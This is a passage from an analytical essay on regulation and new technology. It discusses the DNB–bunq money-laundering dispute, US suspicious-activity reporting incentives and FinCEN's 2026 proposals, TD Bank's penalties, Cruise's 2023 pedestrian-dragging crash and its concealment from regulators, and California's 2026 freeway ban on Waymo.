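The dispute is weak evidence that strict supervision keeps older systems in use. The 2019 instruction could have made questionnaires compulsory whether or not they worked, and it stood for more than three years before the tribunal narrowed it. But bunq was still using machine learning in 2021 and 2022, and nobody has shown that other banks gave up similar plans because of DNB. The ING and ABN Amro settlements show that banks with older methods were not treated leniently either, though those banks are much larger than bunq, so the amounts are not directly comparable. Most importantly, nobody measured how much money laundering the questionnaires missed, so there is no baseline for comparison.

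### Evidence DNB could have asked for

DNB could have asked bunq to try both methods at once. Bunq would put the usual questions to a random half of its new customers and rely on the profile for the rest. After a year, investigators who did not know which group a customer was in would examine a sample from each. They would count the suspicious accounts each method found, the ones it missed, and the innocent customers it wrongly flagged. Both kinds of error matter because a bank can catch more criminals just by flagging more people.

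Launderers are rare, which makes it hard to measure how many the software misses. Suppose investigators examined 3,000 randomly chosen customers whom the software had never flagged, and found no launderers. They could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such customers were launderers, assuming they would recognise one. In a bank with a million customers, nearly a thousand launderers could still go undetected. A cheaper test would feed both methods invented customers modelled on past criminal cases, but it would only show how well the methods recognise familiar schemes.

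DNB picked its 36 files from customers who were high-risk or had unusual transactions. Two-thirds of the files failed, but that is weak evidence about the ordinary customers to whom the regular profile applied. Under Dutch case law, shortcomings in a single file can justify a fine, so DNB had no legal need for a representative sample. It could have drawn one, however, because bunq had given it pseudonymised data on its customers and their transactions.

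A trial of this kind could also expose the bank's past failures if the new method finds criminals that the questionnaires missed. The bank will be reluctant to run one unless the supervisor promises not to punish it for those failures. American regulators have tried to address this problem by giving pilot projects some protection.

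## US money-laundering reports and the penalty for missing one

American banks and other financial firms file more than four million reports a year about customers they suspect of crime. Regulators can fine a bank millions of dollars for failing to report a money launderer, but they do not normally fine it for reporting an innocent customer. A cautious bank therefore has reason to report too many customers. In 2018 regulators promised some tolerance for tests of new software, and in 2026 they proposed to go further.

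### From an alert to a report

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress has extended several times, requires banks to look for signs of crime in their customers' accounts. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, administers the act. Banks must file a currency transaction report for every cash transaction above $10,000, so deciding whether to file one takes no judgement. Criminals avoid these reports by splitting large deposits into smaller ones. Since 1996, banks have therefore also had to file a suspicious activity report on anything they consider suspicious. The government deliberately left "suspicious" vague so that launderers could not plan around it.

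Banks have traditionally looked for suspicious activity with fixed rules written into software. For example, a rule might raise an alert whenever a customer makes three cash deposits of between $8,000 and $10,000 in a week. An analyst then reviews the account and either closes the alert or sends a report to FinCEN, which shares it with investigators. This kind of rule is easy to explain to an examiner, but a busy restaurant will set it off every week, and a launderer who guesses the lower limit will deposit $7,900. A machine-learning system instead gives each customer a risk score based on combinations of features it has linked to past cases.

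If a bank does not report a customer whom prosecutors later convict, the omission is easy to see. AmSouth Bank paid $50 million in 2004 for failing to file reports. A bank faces no comparable consequence for a needless report. Federal law protects it from lawsuits by customers it reports and forbids it to tell them about the report, so few could complain. One bank even reported Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, for money laundering.

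### Takáts's "crying wolf" model

In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), Előd Takáts, then an economist at Princeton University, gave the first formal analysis of how this penalty affects the reports. In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction and receives an imperfect signal of whether the transaction is laundering. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. Investigators can see whether the bank reported, but not the signal. If they uncover laundering that the bank did not report, the government fines the bank.

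Even when the signal is reassuring, the bank cannot be certain. It will report the transaction anyway if

chance that it is laundering × chance that investigators find out × fine > cost of a report.

In an invented example, 100 of every 10,000 transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. It marks 90 laundering transactions and 990 innocent ones as suspicious. Monitoring costs $1 per transaction, a report costs $50, and investigators uncover 1 in 100 of the laundering transactions that the bank doesn't report.

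| Fine for a missed report | Cheapest choice for the bank | Reports | Laundering among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $71,000 | Don't monitor | 0 | None |
| $71,000 to $4.46 million | Report only suspicious transactions | 1,080 | 90 (1 in 12) |
| Above $4.46 million | Report everything | 10,000 | 100 (1 in 100) |

The upper limit comes from the 8,920 transactions with a reassuring signal, of which 10 are laundering. The chance that any one of them leads to a fine is 1 in 89,200, so a $50 report is worth filing once the fine exceeds $4.46 million (89,200 times $50). Above that, the bank reports every transaction, so investigators can't use the reports to tell which ones are laundering. In the model, they then prosecute no more launderers than they would without any reports, even though the bank has spent money on monitoring and paperwork.

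Real banks don't report every customer, but the same pressure can lead them to report weaker and weaker suspicions. Takáts concluded that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government will investigate more harmful laundering more, so a bank that fails to report it is more likely to be caught, and the same fine puts more pressure on the bank to report.

Cheaper reports lower the fine at which a bank starts reporting everything. If drafting software cut the cost of a report from $50 to $5, the bank in the example would report everything once the fine passed $446,000. Takáts foresaw that technology would make reports cheaper and suggested charging banks a per-report fee that the government could return to the industry as a whole. Better detection has the opposite effect. With a signal that is right 99% of the time, the bank would file only 198 reports, half of them correct,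 and would not start reporting everything until the fine reached $49 million. AI might make reports cheaper, improve detection, or both, so its effect on the quality of reports is hard to predict.

### Whether higher fines made reports less useful

The American figures that Takáts collected fit the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to report grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' annual filings grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN worried that banks were filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious", a practice known as defensive filing.

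FinCEN's remark is better evidence than the trend in prosecutions. Prosecutions began to fall before FinCEN issued its first such fines in 2002, although other penalties were already rising. The number of prosecutions also depends on how many investigators are available and which charges prosecutors prefer.

Italian data point the other way. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks' reports before and after inspections. Banks filed more reports afterwards, especially if the authorities had followed up with action, and the increase was not confined to poor reports. This still fits Takáts's model, in which moderate pressure makes a bank start monitoring properly. It also shows that stricter supervision need not swamp investigators with useless reports, though nobody knows how high fines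 would have to be in the United States before it did.

### How many reports investigators use

Financial firms filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in the 2024 fiscal year, or about 12,870 a day, according to FinCEN figures in ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops*, a law firm's summary of FinCEN's next annual review, gives 4.8 million for fiscal 2025. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) cites a lower FinCEN total of 4.1 million for calendar 2025, up about 8% in a year. Banks and credit unions filed 2.19 million of those. The two 2025 periods overlap by nine months, so the two totals probably count different things.

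The best-known figures on false alerts come from a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group that represents large banks and wants lighter rules. In the survey, 19 banks said they had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. That is one report for every 25 alerts, though several alerts can concern the same customer. At the banks that kept track, investigators typically came back with questions about 4% of the reports, but they can also use a report without contacting the bank.

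Government figures make the reports look much more useful. According to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities*, FinCEN counted more than 63.9 million searches of bank reports in fiscal 2025, and 90% of the partner agencies it surveyed called the data valuable. Criminal investigators at the IRS, the tax authority, checked about 94% of their cases against the data that year (IRS, 2026). These agencies have an interest in continued reporting, and the figures don't show how many reports helped to solve a case. FinCEN's search portal had just over 12,000 users in 2024. If that number stayed about the same and those users made all the searches, each averaged about 20 per working day, which suggests that many were routine name checks.

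Some reports clearly help investigators. The cases that agencies nominated for FinCEN's latest law-enforcement awards drew on more than 16,000 bank reports and led to 96 convictions, according to Traders Union's *FinCEN highlights seven BSA-driven cases in law enforcement awards*. But agencies picked their best cases, and 16,000 is a tiny share of the reports that banks file. Neither the banks' figures nor the government's show how many of the other reports investigators did not need.

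### Machine learning against fixed rules

In 2020 Martin Jullum of the Norwegian Computing Center and colleagues published a test of machine learning on data from Norway's largest bank. They trained a model on ordinary transactions, alerts that the bank's analysts had dismissed, and cases the bank had reported to the authorities. The model identified transactions worth investigating better than the bank's existing system did.

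That result is encouraging, but the model was trained to predict which cases the bank would report, and nobody knew how many of those customers were laundering money. Launderers the bank had never noticed counted as innocent. In an invented example, 1,000 of a bank's customers are launderers, and its rules have caught 100 of them. A new model finds 95 of those 100 and another 60 that the rules missed. It has caught 155 launderers, 55 more than the rules did, but judged against the bank's records it would appear to have missed 5 launderers and flagged 60 innocent people.

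Researchers can avoid this problem by using invented customers. In 2023 the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, tested several methods on artificial payment data that included simulated launderers. Methods that combined machine learning with data from several banks found more launderers, with fewer false alarms, than rules that each bank applied to its own data. But this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from machine learning and how much from pooling the data, and real launderers may not behave like simulated ones.

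National totals don't provide the missing baseline either. Takáts cites a standard estimate that criminals launder between 2% and 5% of the world's economic output. That estimate is so rough that a new system could catch twice as many launderers without visibly changing it. A supervisor therefore can't tell how much laundering the old rules let through, although it can count each case a new system misses once prosecutors have found it.

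### The 2018 statement on pilot projects

On 3 December 2018 FinCEN and four banking regulators encouraged banks to try new technology, including AI, against money laundering. In a press release that day, *Treasury's FinCEN and Federal Banking Agencies Issue Joint Statement*, the Treasury said that supervisors should not criticize a bank merely for running a pilot project, even if it failed. It added that gaps the project exposed in the bank's existing controls "will not necessarily result in supervisory action".

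The promise about failed trials is fairly clear, but a bank may have more to fear from a successful one, as with the trial that DNB could have asked bunq to run. If new software finds 200 suspicious accounts that the old rules missed, the bank may have to file reports that are months late, and the words "not necessarily" still allow an examiner to act against it.

*Regulatory Support for Innovative Compliance Measures*, by V. Gerard Comizio, Michael Gershberg and Nathan Brownback, described the statement as comfort for banks, "though not formal safe harbors". Banks still had to meet every existing requirement while they experimented. They could ask FinCEN for an exemption to test a new tool, somewhat like a regulatory sandbox, but they had to keep their overall controls effective. The regulators also promised not to "penalize or criticize" a bank that chose not to innovate, as long as its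 existing program was effective and suited to its risks. A bank with a tolerable old system therefore got a firmer assurance for keeping it than for testing a replacement.

The statement also came only from regulators, so the Justice Department and state authorities could still bring their own cases. Banks had worried about this since a prosecutor in Mississippi brought criminal charges against AmSouth. In 2006, Takáts had proposed something firmer, a guarantee that banks with good reporting records would face no fines under the Bank Secrecy Act for a set period.

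It is hard to tell whether the statement led more banks to adopt new software. Some were already using AI for monitoring in 2018, so the earlier rules had not stopped everyone. In 2021 banks and others told regulators of another obstacle, the fear that examiners would hold anti-money-laundering software to general guidance on checking financial models. FinCEN now agrees that this guidance may be burdensome and a poor fit. According to the law firm Pillsbury, FinCEN's 2026 proposal also tries to remove disincentives to using AI. That suggests some disincentives remained after the 2018 assurances, but it does not show how many banks kept their old rules because of supervisors. Others may have found the new software too expensive or unsuitable, which FinCEN accepts may be true of smaller banks.

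### FinCEN's April 2026 proposal

FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a proposed rule published on 10 April, is based on the view that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction. FinCEN would separate the design of a bank's program from how the bank carries it out. If the design is sound, FinCEN and the banking regulators acting on its behalf could take major action under the program rule only over a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out, not over isolated or technical lapses.

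FinCEN gives examples of what would still count as a serious failure:

- staff who consistently ignore warnings that the program is seriously deficient
- monitoring systems that fail to capture material volumes or types of transactions
- weak risk assessments, including those caused by faulty data, that materially harm the bank's controls

The proposal would make two other changes relevant to new tools. FinCEN's director would consider whether a bank had done useful innovative work, including "effective use of artificial intelligence", when deciding whether to act against it or reviewing another regulator's plan to do so. A banking regulator acting under FinCEN's authority would also have to give FinCEN at least 30 days' notice before a major supervisory action and consider its views, though the regulator could act sooner to deal with an unsafe practice. FinCEN hopes this will make examiners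 more consistent and more interested in results.

FinCEN also says that a bank experimenting responsibly will face no extra risk of major action "solely based on the use of innovative technologies". This assurance is firmer than the 2018 wording, but it appears in FinCEN's explanation of the rule, not among the provisions FinCEN describes for the rule itself. The credit for AI depends on "demonstrable outputs", which a pilot run in good faith will not have if it fails.

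A successful pilot could still get a bank into trouble. If the new software showed that the old rules had missed a whole type of laundering, that gap would match one of FinCEN's own examples of serious failure. Fixing the problem quickly would help the bank, since FinCEN is largely concerned with banks that fail to address warnings. But FinCEN does not promise to overlook what happened before the bank discovered the problem.

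The distinction between a program's design and its execution may also favour older systems. The higher threshold does not protect a bank whose program is badly designed, and replacing fixed rules with machine learning changes the design. An examiner who distrusts the new software could argue that the bank never had a sound program. A bank with familiar rules is more likely to face complaints only about how it applied them. FinCEN tries to prevent this by telling examiners not to substitute their judgement for a bank's reasonable decisions, but people will disagree about what is reasonable.

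The main change would apply equally to old and new methods, so it would not make the new method more attractive by comparison, though it would reduce the penalty for a mistake during the switch. It could also reduce defensive filing, as Takáts would expect. But some banks might monitor less if they thought regulators would overlook the results, and FinCEN has no measured baseline with which to detect this quickly.

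### The Federal Reserve's version and the objections

The Federal Reserve, which supervises some banks, did not join the April proposal. On 7 July 2026 it issued its own, which would cover 858 institutions, according to Orrick's *Fed proposes risk-based BSA/AML program requirements for supervised banks* (2026). The Fed proposed the same "significant or systemic" threshold but left out the duty to consult FinCEN, and asked the public whether to add one. WilmerHale's *Federal Reserve Follows (To a Degree) FinCEN and Other Banking Agencies* (2026) notes that this departs from the Treasury's aim of uniform rules. Two banks with the same fault could face different procedures if they have different supervisors.

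Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr voted against the proposal, objecting to "a new, undefined standard" that he feared would make it harder for the Federal Reserve to show whether a bank was complying. The agencies ask in both proposals whether "significant or systemic failure" needs clarification, so they know the phrase is open to dispute. A bank that cannot tell where the threshold lies may also keep filing defensively, which could undermine the purpose of the change. FinCEN acknowledges that its consultation plan would add another layer of review to examinations.

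Both rules were still proposals in late October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). FinCEN has proposed that its rule take effect 12 months after the final version is issued, which would be late 2027 at the earliest. On 17 November FinCEN proposed a separate rule on how banks check their customers, according to an announcement by the FDIC (2026), a banking regulator. Comments on that proposal are due 60 days after it is published.

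### What happened at TD Bank

In October 2024 TD Bank and its parent company pleaded guilty in a US money-laundering case and agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion in criminal penalties. Regulators' penalties brought the total to about $3.1 billion. FinCEN's share was $1.3 billion, nearly all the civil penalties that OlarteMoure reports for fiscal 2025.

The bank's monitoring system was old, and its managers knew it had gaps. According to the Justice Department, the bank made no significant changes to its automated monitoring between 2014 and 2022. From 2018 to early 2024, the system did not check 92% of the bank's transactions by value, or about $18.3 trillion. One launderer moved more than $470 million through the bank's branches and gave employees gift cards worth over $57,000. Five employees helped another group launder money to Colombia.

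These were not honest errors, because the bank did not take reasonable care and left known faults uncorrected for years. FinCEN's 2026 proposal would not have excused them. A system that does not monitor 92% of transactions by value fails to capture "material volumes", and the proposal leaves criminal liability unchanged.

TD Bank kept a worse old method in use. Prosecutors blamed managers who refused to let the compliance budget grow from year to year, and fear of being punished for trying a new method does not explain it. An earlier and heavier penalty might have fixed the problem, but more tolerance for mistakes would not have.

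Regulators have continued to punish wilful violations while proposing to tolerate smaller ones. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its second penalty against the firm, according to Morrison Foerster. A month earlier, Swedbank agreed to pay New York's financial regulator $50 million for withholding information about its dealings with Mossack Fonseca, the law firm at the centre of the Panama Papers leak. The Swedbank penalty was not for any failure to stop money laundering.

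## The suspension of Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco

On 24 October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM). Three weeks earlier, one of its cars had dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and Cruise had not told state regulators about the dragging. Like Swedbank, Cruise paid fines for withholding information. It also lost its right to operate, and its robotaxi service never returned.

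### California's permits

Two California agencies must approve a driverless taxi. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, who sits in the car and can take over, for testing without one, and for deployment, meaning ordinary commercial use. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the car may carry passengers. CPUC (2022) describes four passenger permits, each requiring a DMV permit.

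| CPUC permit | DMV permit required | Safety driver | Fares allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered Pilot | Testing with a driver | Yes | No |
| Driverless Pilot | Driverless testing | No | No |
| Drivered Deployment | Deployment | Yes | Yes |
| Driverless Deployment | Deployment | No | Yes |

This is a fairly light form of entry review. According to a background paper for a California Assembly hearing, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV's 2018 rules let a company that wanted a deployment permit certify for itself that its cars could obey the rules of the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, did not license driving software. It collected crash reports and dealt with defects through recalls. San Francisco officials issued no permits and could only object.

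Cruise began offering driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and charging for them in June 2022. On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission let it expand to round-the-clock service. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire engine. The only formal sanction open to the California Department of Motor Vehicles was to suspend or revoke a permit. It instead asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

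### The collision of 2 October

In January 2024, Cruise filed two reports with the CPUC, an investigation by its outside lawyers, Quinn Emanuel, and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent (Cruise, 2024). Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for more than 25 years, used both to reconstruct the events second by second in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

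At about 9.30 pm an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove towards the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, and a woman stepped into the crosswalk against the pedestrian signal. She passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
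|---|---|
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| 0.78 before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| 0.25 before | The Cruise software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph and then runs over her |
| 1.78 after | The car stops |
| 1.83 after | The car moves off again with her underneath |
| 8.8 after | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

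The Nissan's driver fled, and the police judged that driver "most at fault".

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid hitting her, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have. Koopman objects that, by Exponent's own calculations, the car would have missed her if it had braked the moment she entered its lane. Both can be right, because only a computer could have reacted in the time available. At 18.4 mph the car was covering 27 feet a second, and a hard stop from that speed takes about 14 feet, so it had roughly a quarter of a second to start braking, and it took about half a second.

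Koopman also argues that the car should have driven more cautiously earlier. It sped up by 8 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software predicted that her path and the Nissan's would cross, but it did not account for a possible collision between them.

The dragging was a clearer failure. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but it was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong. It moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping, before any remote operator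 could step in, and stopped again only after her body had made a wheel slip. Had the wheel not slipped, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because people had criticised them heavily for blocking traffic. This is conjecture, but if it is right, pressure over a visible nuisance helped to produce a more dangerous fault.

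### What Cruise told its regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. That day the company met separately with NHTSA and the DMV. By most of its employees' accounts, it played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging. The internet connection was poor, and nobody mentioned the dragging. The DMV says the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and one of the Cruise employees present agreed. The DMV learned of the car's second movement from another government agency.

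City police, fire and transport officials also saw the video that day, without technical problems. They noticed the car moving with the woman underneath, and Cruise confirmed this when they asked about it.

Cruise's written reports are harder to excuse. NHTSA received the full video within hours of its meeting with Cruise, but the company's one-day and ten-day reports to the agency did not mention that the car had dragged a woman. A paralegal with little supervision filed them. According to Koopman, though, internal messages show that a deputy general counsel and the communications director had approved an account that omitted the dragging. On 19 October Cruise sent the CPUC the video with a written summary that said the car had pulled over but not that the woman was under it.

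Early news stories blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, partly because the fire department's statement had done so. Cruise's managers were preoccupied with this accusation. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege", and another wanted to release an "exonerating video". The managers showed journalists a clip without the dragging, and kept doing so for hours after they knew the dragging had happened.

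Quinn Emanuel criticised "poor leadership" and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. That finding deserves limited weight because Cruise and GM were the firm's clients and it did not interview the regulators. The firm also heard second-hand that an employee had said "we dodged a bullet" after the DMV meeting.

Ten months later, Cruise admitted to giving NHTSA a false record in order to "impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. That crime requires intent, so the omissions can no longer all be treated as honest errors. The admission doesn't flatly contradict Quinn Emanuel's account, because the admission concerns a written report, while Quinn Emanuel relied heavily on the attempts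 to play the video.

### Penalties for the collision, the dragging and the omissions

| Date | Consequence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | DMV suspends the deployment and driverless testing permits | The dragging and the failure to disclose it |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 vehicles to change their software | The dragging |
| By June 2024 | Cruise pays the pedestrian a reported $8 million | Her injuries |
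| June 2024 | CPUC imposes a $112,500 penalty | Withholding information for 15 days |
| September 2024 | NHTSA imposes a $1.5 million fine | Incomplete reporting |
| November 2024 | Cruise agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine | The false report to NHTSA |

SFist (2024), a local news site, reported the settlement figure. According to Carrier Management (2024), the CPUC imposed the maximum penalty, $7,500 a day, and Cruise had offered $75,000. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* gives NHTSA's fine. The criminal case ended in a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal, 2024), under which prosecutors drop the charge if the company keeps to the terms.

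No regulator punished Cruise for the first impact. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) describes the impact but suspends the deployment permit on the grounds that the pull-over showed the cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The three fines, about $2.1 million in total, were all for what Cruise reported or failed to report.

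It is hard to know whether the DMV would have suspended Cruise for the dragging alone. Quinn Emanuel called the order a "self-inflicted wound", which suggests that candour might have prevented it. But the DMV's treatment of another company, Pony.ai, suggests that it might have suspended Cruise anyway. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign after its driving software shut down. The DMV swiftly revoked the company's permit, although Pony.ai fixed the faulty code at once. The DMV let the cars back by late 2022, but only with a safety driver. The California Assembly's paper mentions no concealment in that case, so the DMV could evidently revoke a permit for an error alone.

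### Why the service ended

The DMV's orders applied only in California and still allowed Cruise to test there with safety drivers, but within days Cruise chose to stop driverless service in all its markets, telling NHTSA that it wanted to rebuild public trust. Eleven employees involved in briefing regulators left, Cruise's chief executive resigned, and in December 2023 the company cut its workforce by 24%. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver in California.

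In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. (The California Assembly's paper dates the decision to October.) GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It kept the technology for the driver-assistance system in its private cars.

The fines were too small to explain that decision, at about 0.02% of what GM had spent. The suspension matters more because its effects can't be separated from the costs GM cited. For more than a year, Cruise paid its engineers while earning no driverless fares in its home city. Its rival Waymo kept its permits and by September 2025 was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California. Cruise would have needed a great deal of money even without the suspension, but falling behind made the investment look worse. It is unknown whether GM would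 have continued if Cruise had not been suspended, but Waymo's growth shows that a company could run driverless taxis under California's rules.

### Cruise's crash rate and the human baseline

Cruise described the October collision as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. A single injury is too little data to estimate the underlying rate precisely, because it is statistically compatible with anything from one such injury every 900,000 miles to one every 200 million.

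Deaths are even rarer. In July 2023, Philip Koopman told a House of Representatives subcommittee that average American drivers have about one fatality per 100 million miles (*Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023). To be 95% confident of doing at least as well, a company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death, about 60 times as far as Cruise had driven.

Minor crashes are common enough to compare sooner. In September 2023 Cruise reported that in its first million driverless miles its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, and 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. Those drivers were the right kind of baseline because they did similar work on similar streets. But Cruise had assessed its own crashes, and Koopman had testified two months earlier that no independently vetted data showed automated driving to be safer. A crash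 rate also leaves out the harm done when a stalled car delays an ambulance. Cruise's cars may well have had fewer ordinary collisions than human drivers, but nobody knew whether they caused fewer serious injuries.

### Koopman's case for stricter oversight

Koopman does not think driverless cars should have to be perfect. But he argues that without firm rules, companies will be tempted to put deployment ahead of safety, because they must reach milestones to secure their next round of funding. Their software also handles what it has learned well but copes badly with unexpected situations, which are common on roads. He wanted Congress to make companies publish their crash data and follow the safety standards their own industry had written. He also wanted the maker of a "computer driver" to owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver does.

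After the collision he also criticized how Cruise operated, saying that a car that has just hit somebody should wait for a remote operator before moving and that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early.

The first criticism is hard to answer. Remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, so waiting for them would have taken little time and could have prevented the car from dragging the woman. The second involves a trade-off. A safety driver would probably have stopped the car, but paying one in every car removes much of the reason for having a driverless taxi. Whether safety drivers are worth the expense depends on how often they prevent serious harm, which nobody had measured.

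Steven Shladover, a retired transport researcher, argues in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* that companies should have to show regulators before deployment, with test evidence, how they have dealt with each foreseeable hazard. His reason is that American drivers have an injury crash about once in every 61,000 hours, or seven years of driving day and night, and software rarely runs that long without a serious failure.

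Koopman's duty of care would hold human and computer drivers to the same standard. An ordinary human driver probably could not have avoided the first impact, so Cruise would have a good defence to a claim over the car's late braking, though perhaps a weaker one over its speeding up near the crosswalk. Cruise would have almost no defence for the dragging. The DMV made a similar distinction when it left the first impact out of its grounds for the suspension. Koopman also wrote that one serious crash should not by itself end the development of the technology.

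### Blame for a crash that another driver caused

Cruise's managers had some reason to fear unfair blame for the first impact. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 5,903 participants in total. Participants judged accidents that another driver had caused, in which the vehicle not at fault was either automated or driven by a person. They held the maker of the automated vehicle more liable than either the driver or the maker of the human-driven vehicle.

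The researchers' explanation is that an automated car attracts attention, so people imagine what it might have done differently to prevent the accident and think less about what a human in the same position might have done. The early coverage of the San Francisco collision fits this explanation well, because some of it left out the Nissan.

Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated vehicles more, but the cars in their study had made mistakes. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues described crashes that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control of the car. When only one of them had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had, participants blamed the machine less than the human. Whether people judge machines more harshly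 therefore seems to depend on who else they can blame, and they may easily overlook an unidentified hit-and-run driver.

These are judgements about short written cases, and they don't show what a regulator will do. In San Francisco, the press blamed the Cruise car for the collision, while the DMV punished the company for what happened afterwards. Unequal blame may still have done harm indirectly, because managers intent on proving that the Nissan was at fault neglected to tell regulators about the dragging. That helps to explain the omissions but doesn't excuse them, since a company can correct a false story about who hit the pedestrian first and disclose the dragging in the same meeting.

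### Whether the suspension kept a worse method in use

Cruise's suspension is a poor example of strict supervision keeping an older, less safe system in use. The company's cars had not been proven better than human drivers at avoiding serious injuries, its false report was not an honest error, and a competitor continued to replace human drivers in the same city.

The suspension was nevertheless much harsher than anything human drivers face as a group. The Nissan's driver hit a woman without braking and left her in the road, and nobody proposed to take other drivers off the streets. There was a good reason to treat Cruise's cars differently, because they all needed the same correction and any of them might have repeated the dragging. One driver's flight is little evidence of how other drivers will behave.

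That reason weakens once the fault is fixed. By 2 November 2023 Cruise had developed an update and told NHTSA that it would have kept the car still after the impact. After that, the case for keeping Cruise's cars off the road depended on whether the update worked, what other faults might remain, and whether Cruise could be trusted to report them. Cruise's concealment made the last two questions much harder to answer, so the DMV had a safety reason to continue the suspension as well as a reason to punish the company.

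In April 2026 the DMV adopted rules that gave it new powers to shrink a company's fleet, limit its hours or area, or require a person in the car under certain conditions. With those powers, it could have dealt with the software fault separately and reserved full suspension for the concealment. The new rules also require companies to send the DMV crash reports for deployed cars. The 2018 rules had required them only for cars under a testing permit, and the car that dragged the pedestrian was operating under a deployment permit.

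## California's 2026 ban on Waymo's driverless freeway trips

On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on the state's freeways because several had driven into closed construction zones. Waymo could still carry passengers on ordinary streets, so the order was much narrower than the one that took Cruise's driverless cars off every road in the state. The ban may have moved some passengers to a more dangerous way of travelling, since Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, but Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, the only roads the ban affects.

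### Two freeway pauses in one year

Waymo began selling freeway trips in California in November 2025, after its cars had driven themselves on freeways for years (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The service eventually covered the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

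Waymo's trouble with construction zones started the following spring. NHTSA cited 13 cases in Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). One passenger, quoted in Barmann's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026), wrote that a Waymo had "blasted through cones", swerved around huge trucks and sped away from the police. After several cars drove into work zones on 18 May, the DMV imposed a first set of restrictions and Waymo stopped its freeway trips nationwide. In June the company recalled thousands of cars for a software update meant to help them handle construction and emergency closures. By 29 July they were starting to return to freeways, according to Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

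The update did not solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to Long Beach Post's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars during a traffic break, in which police drive across the lanes to slow everyone behind them. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, an officer swerved in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

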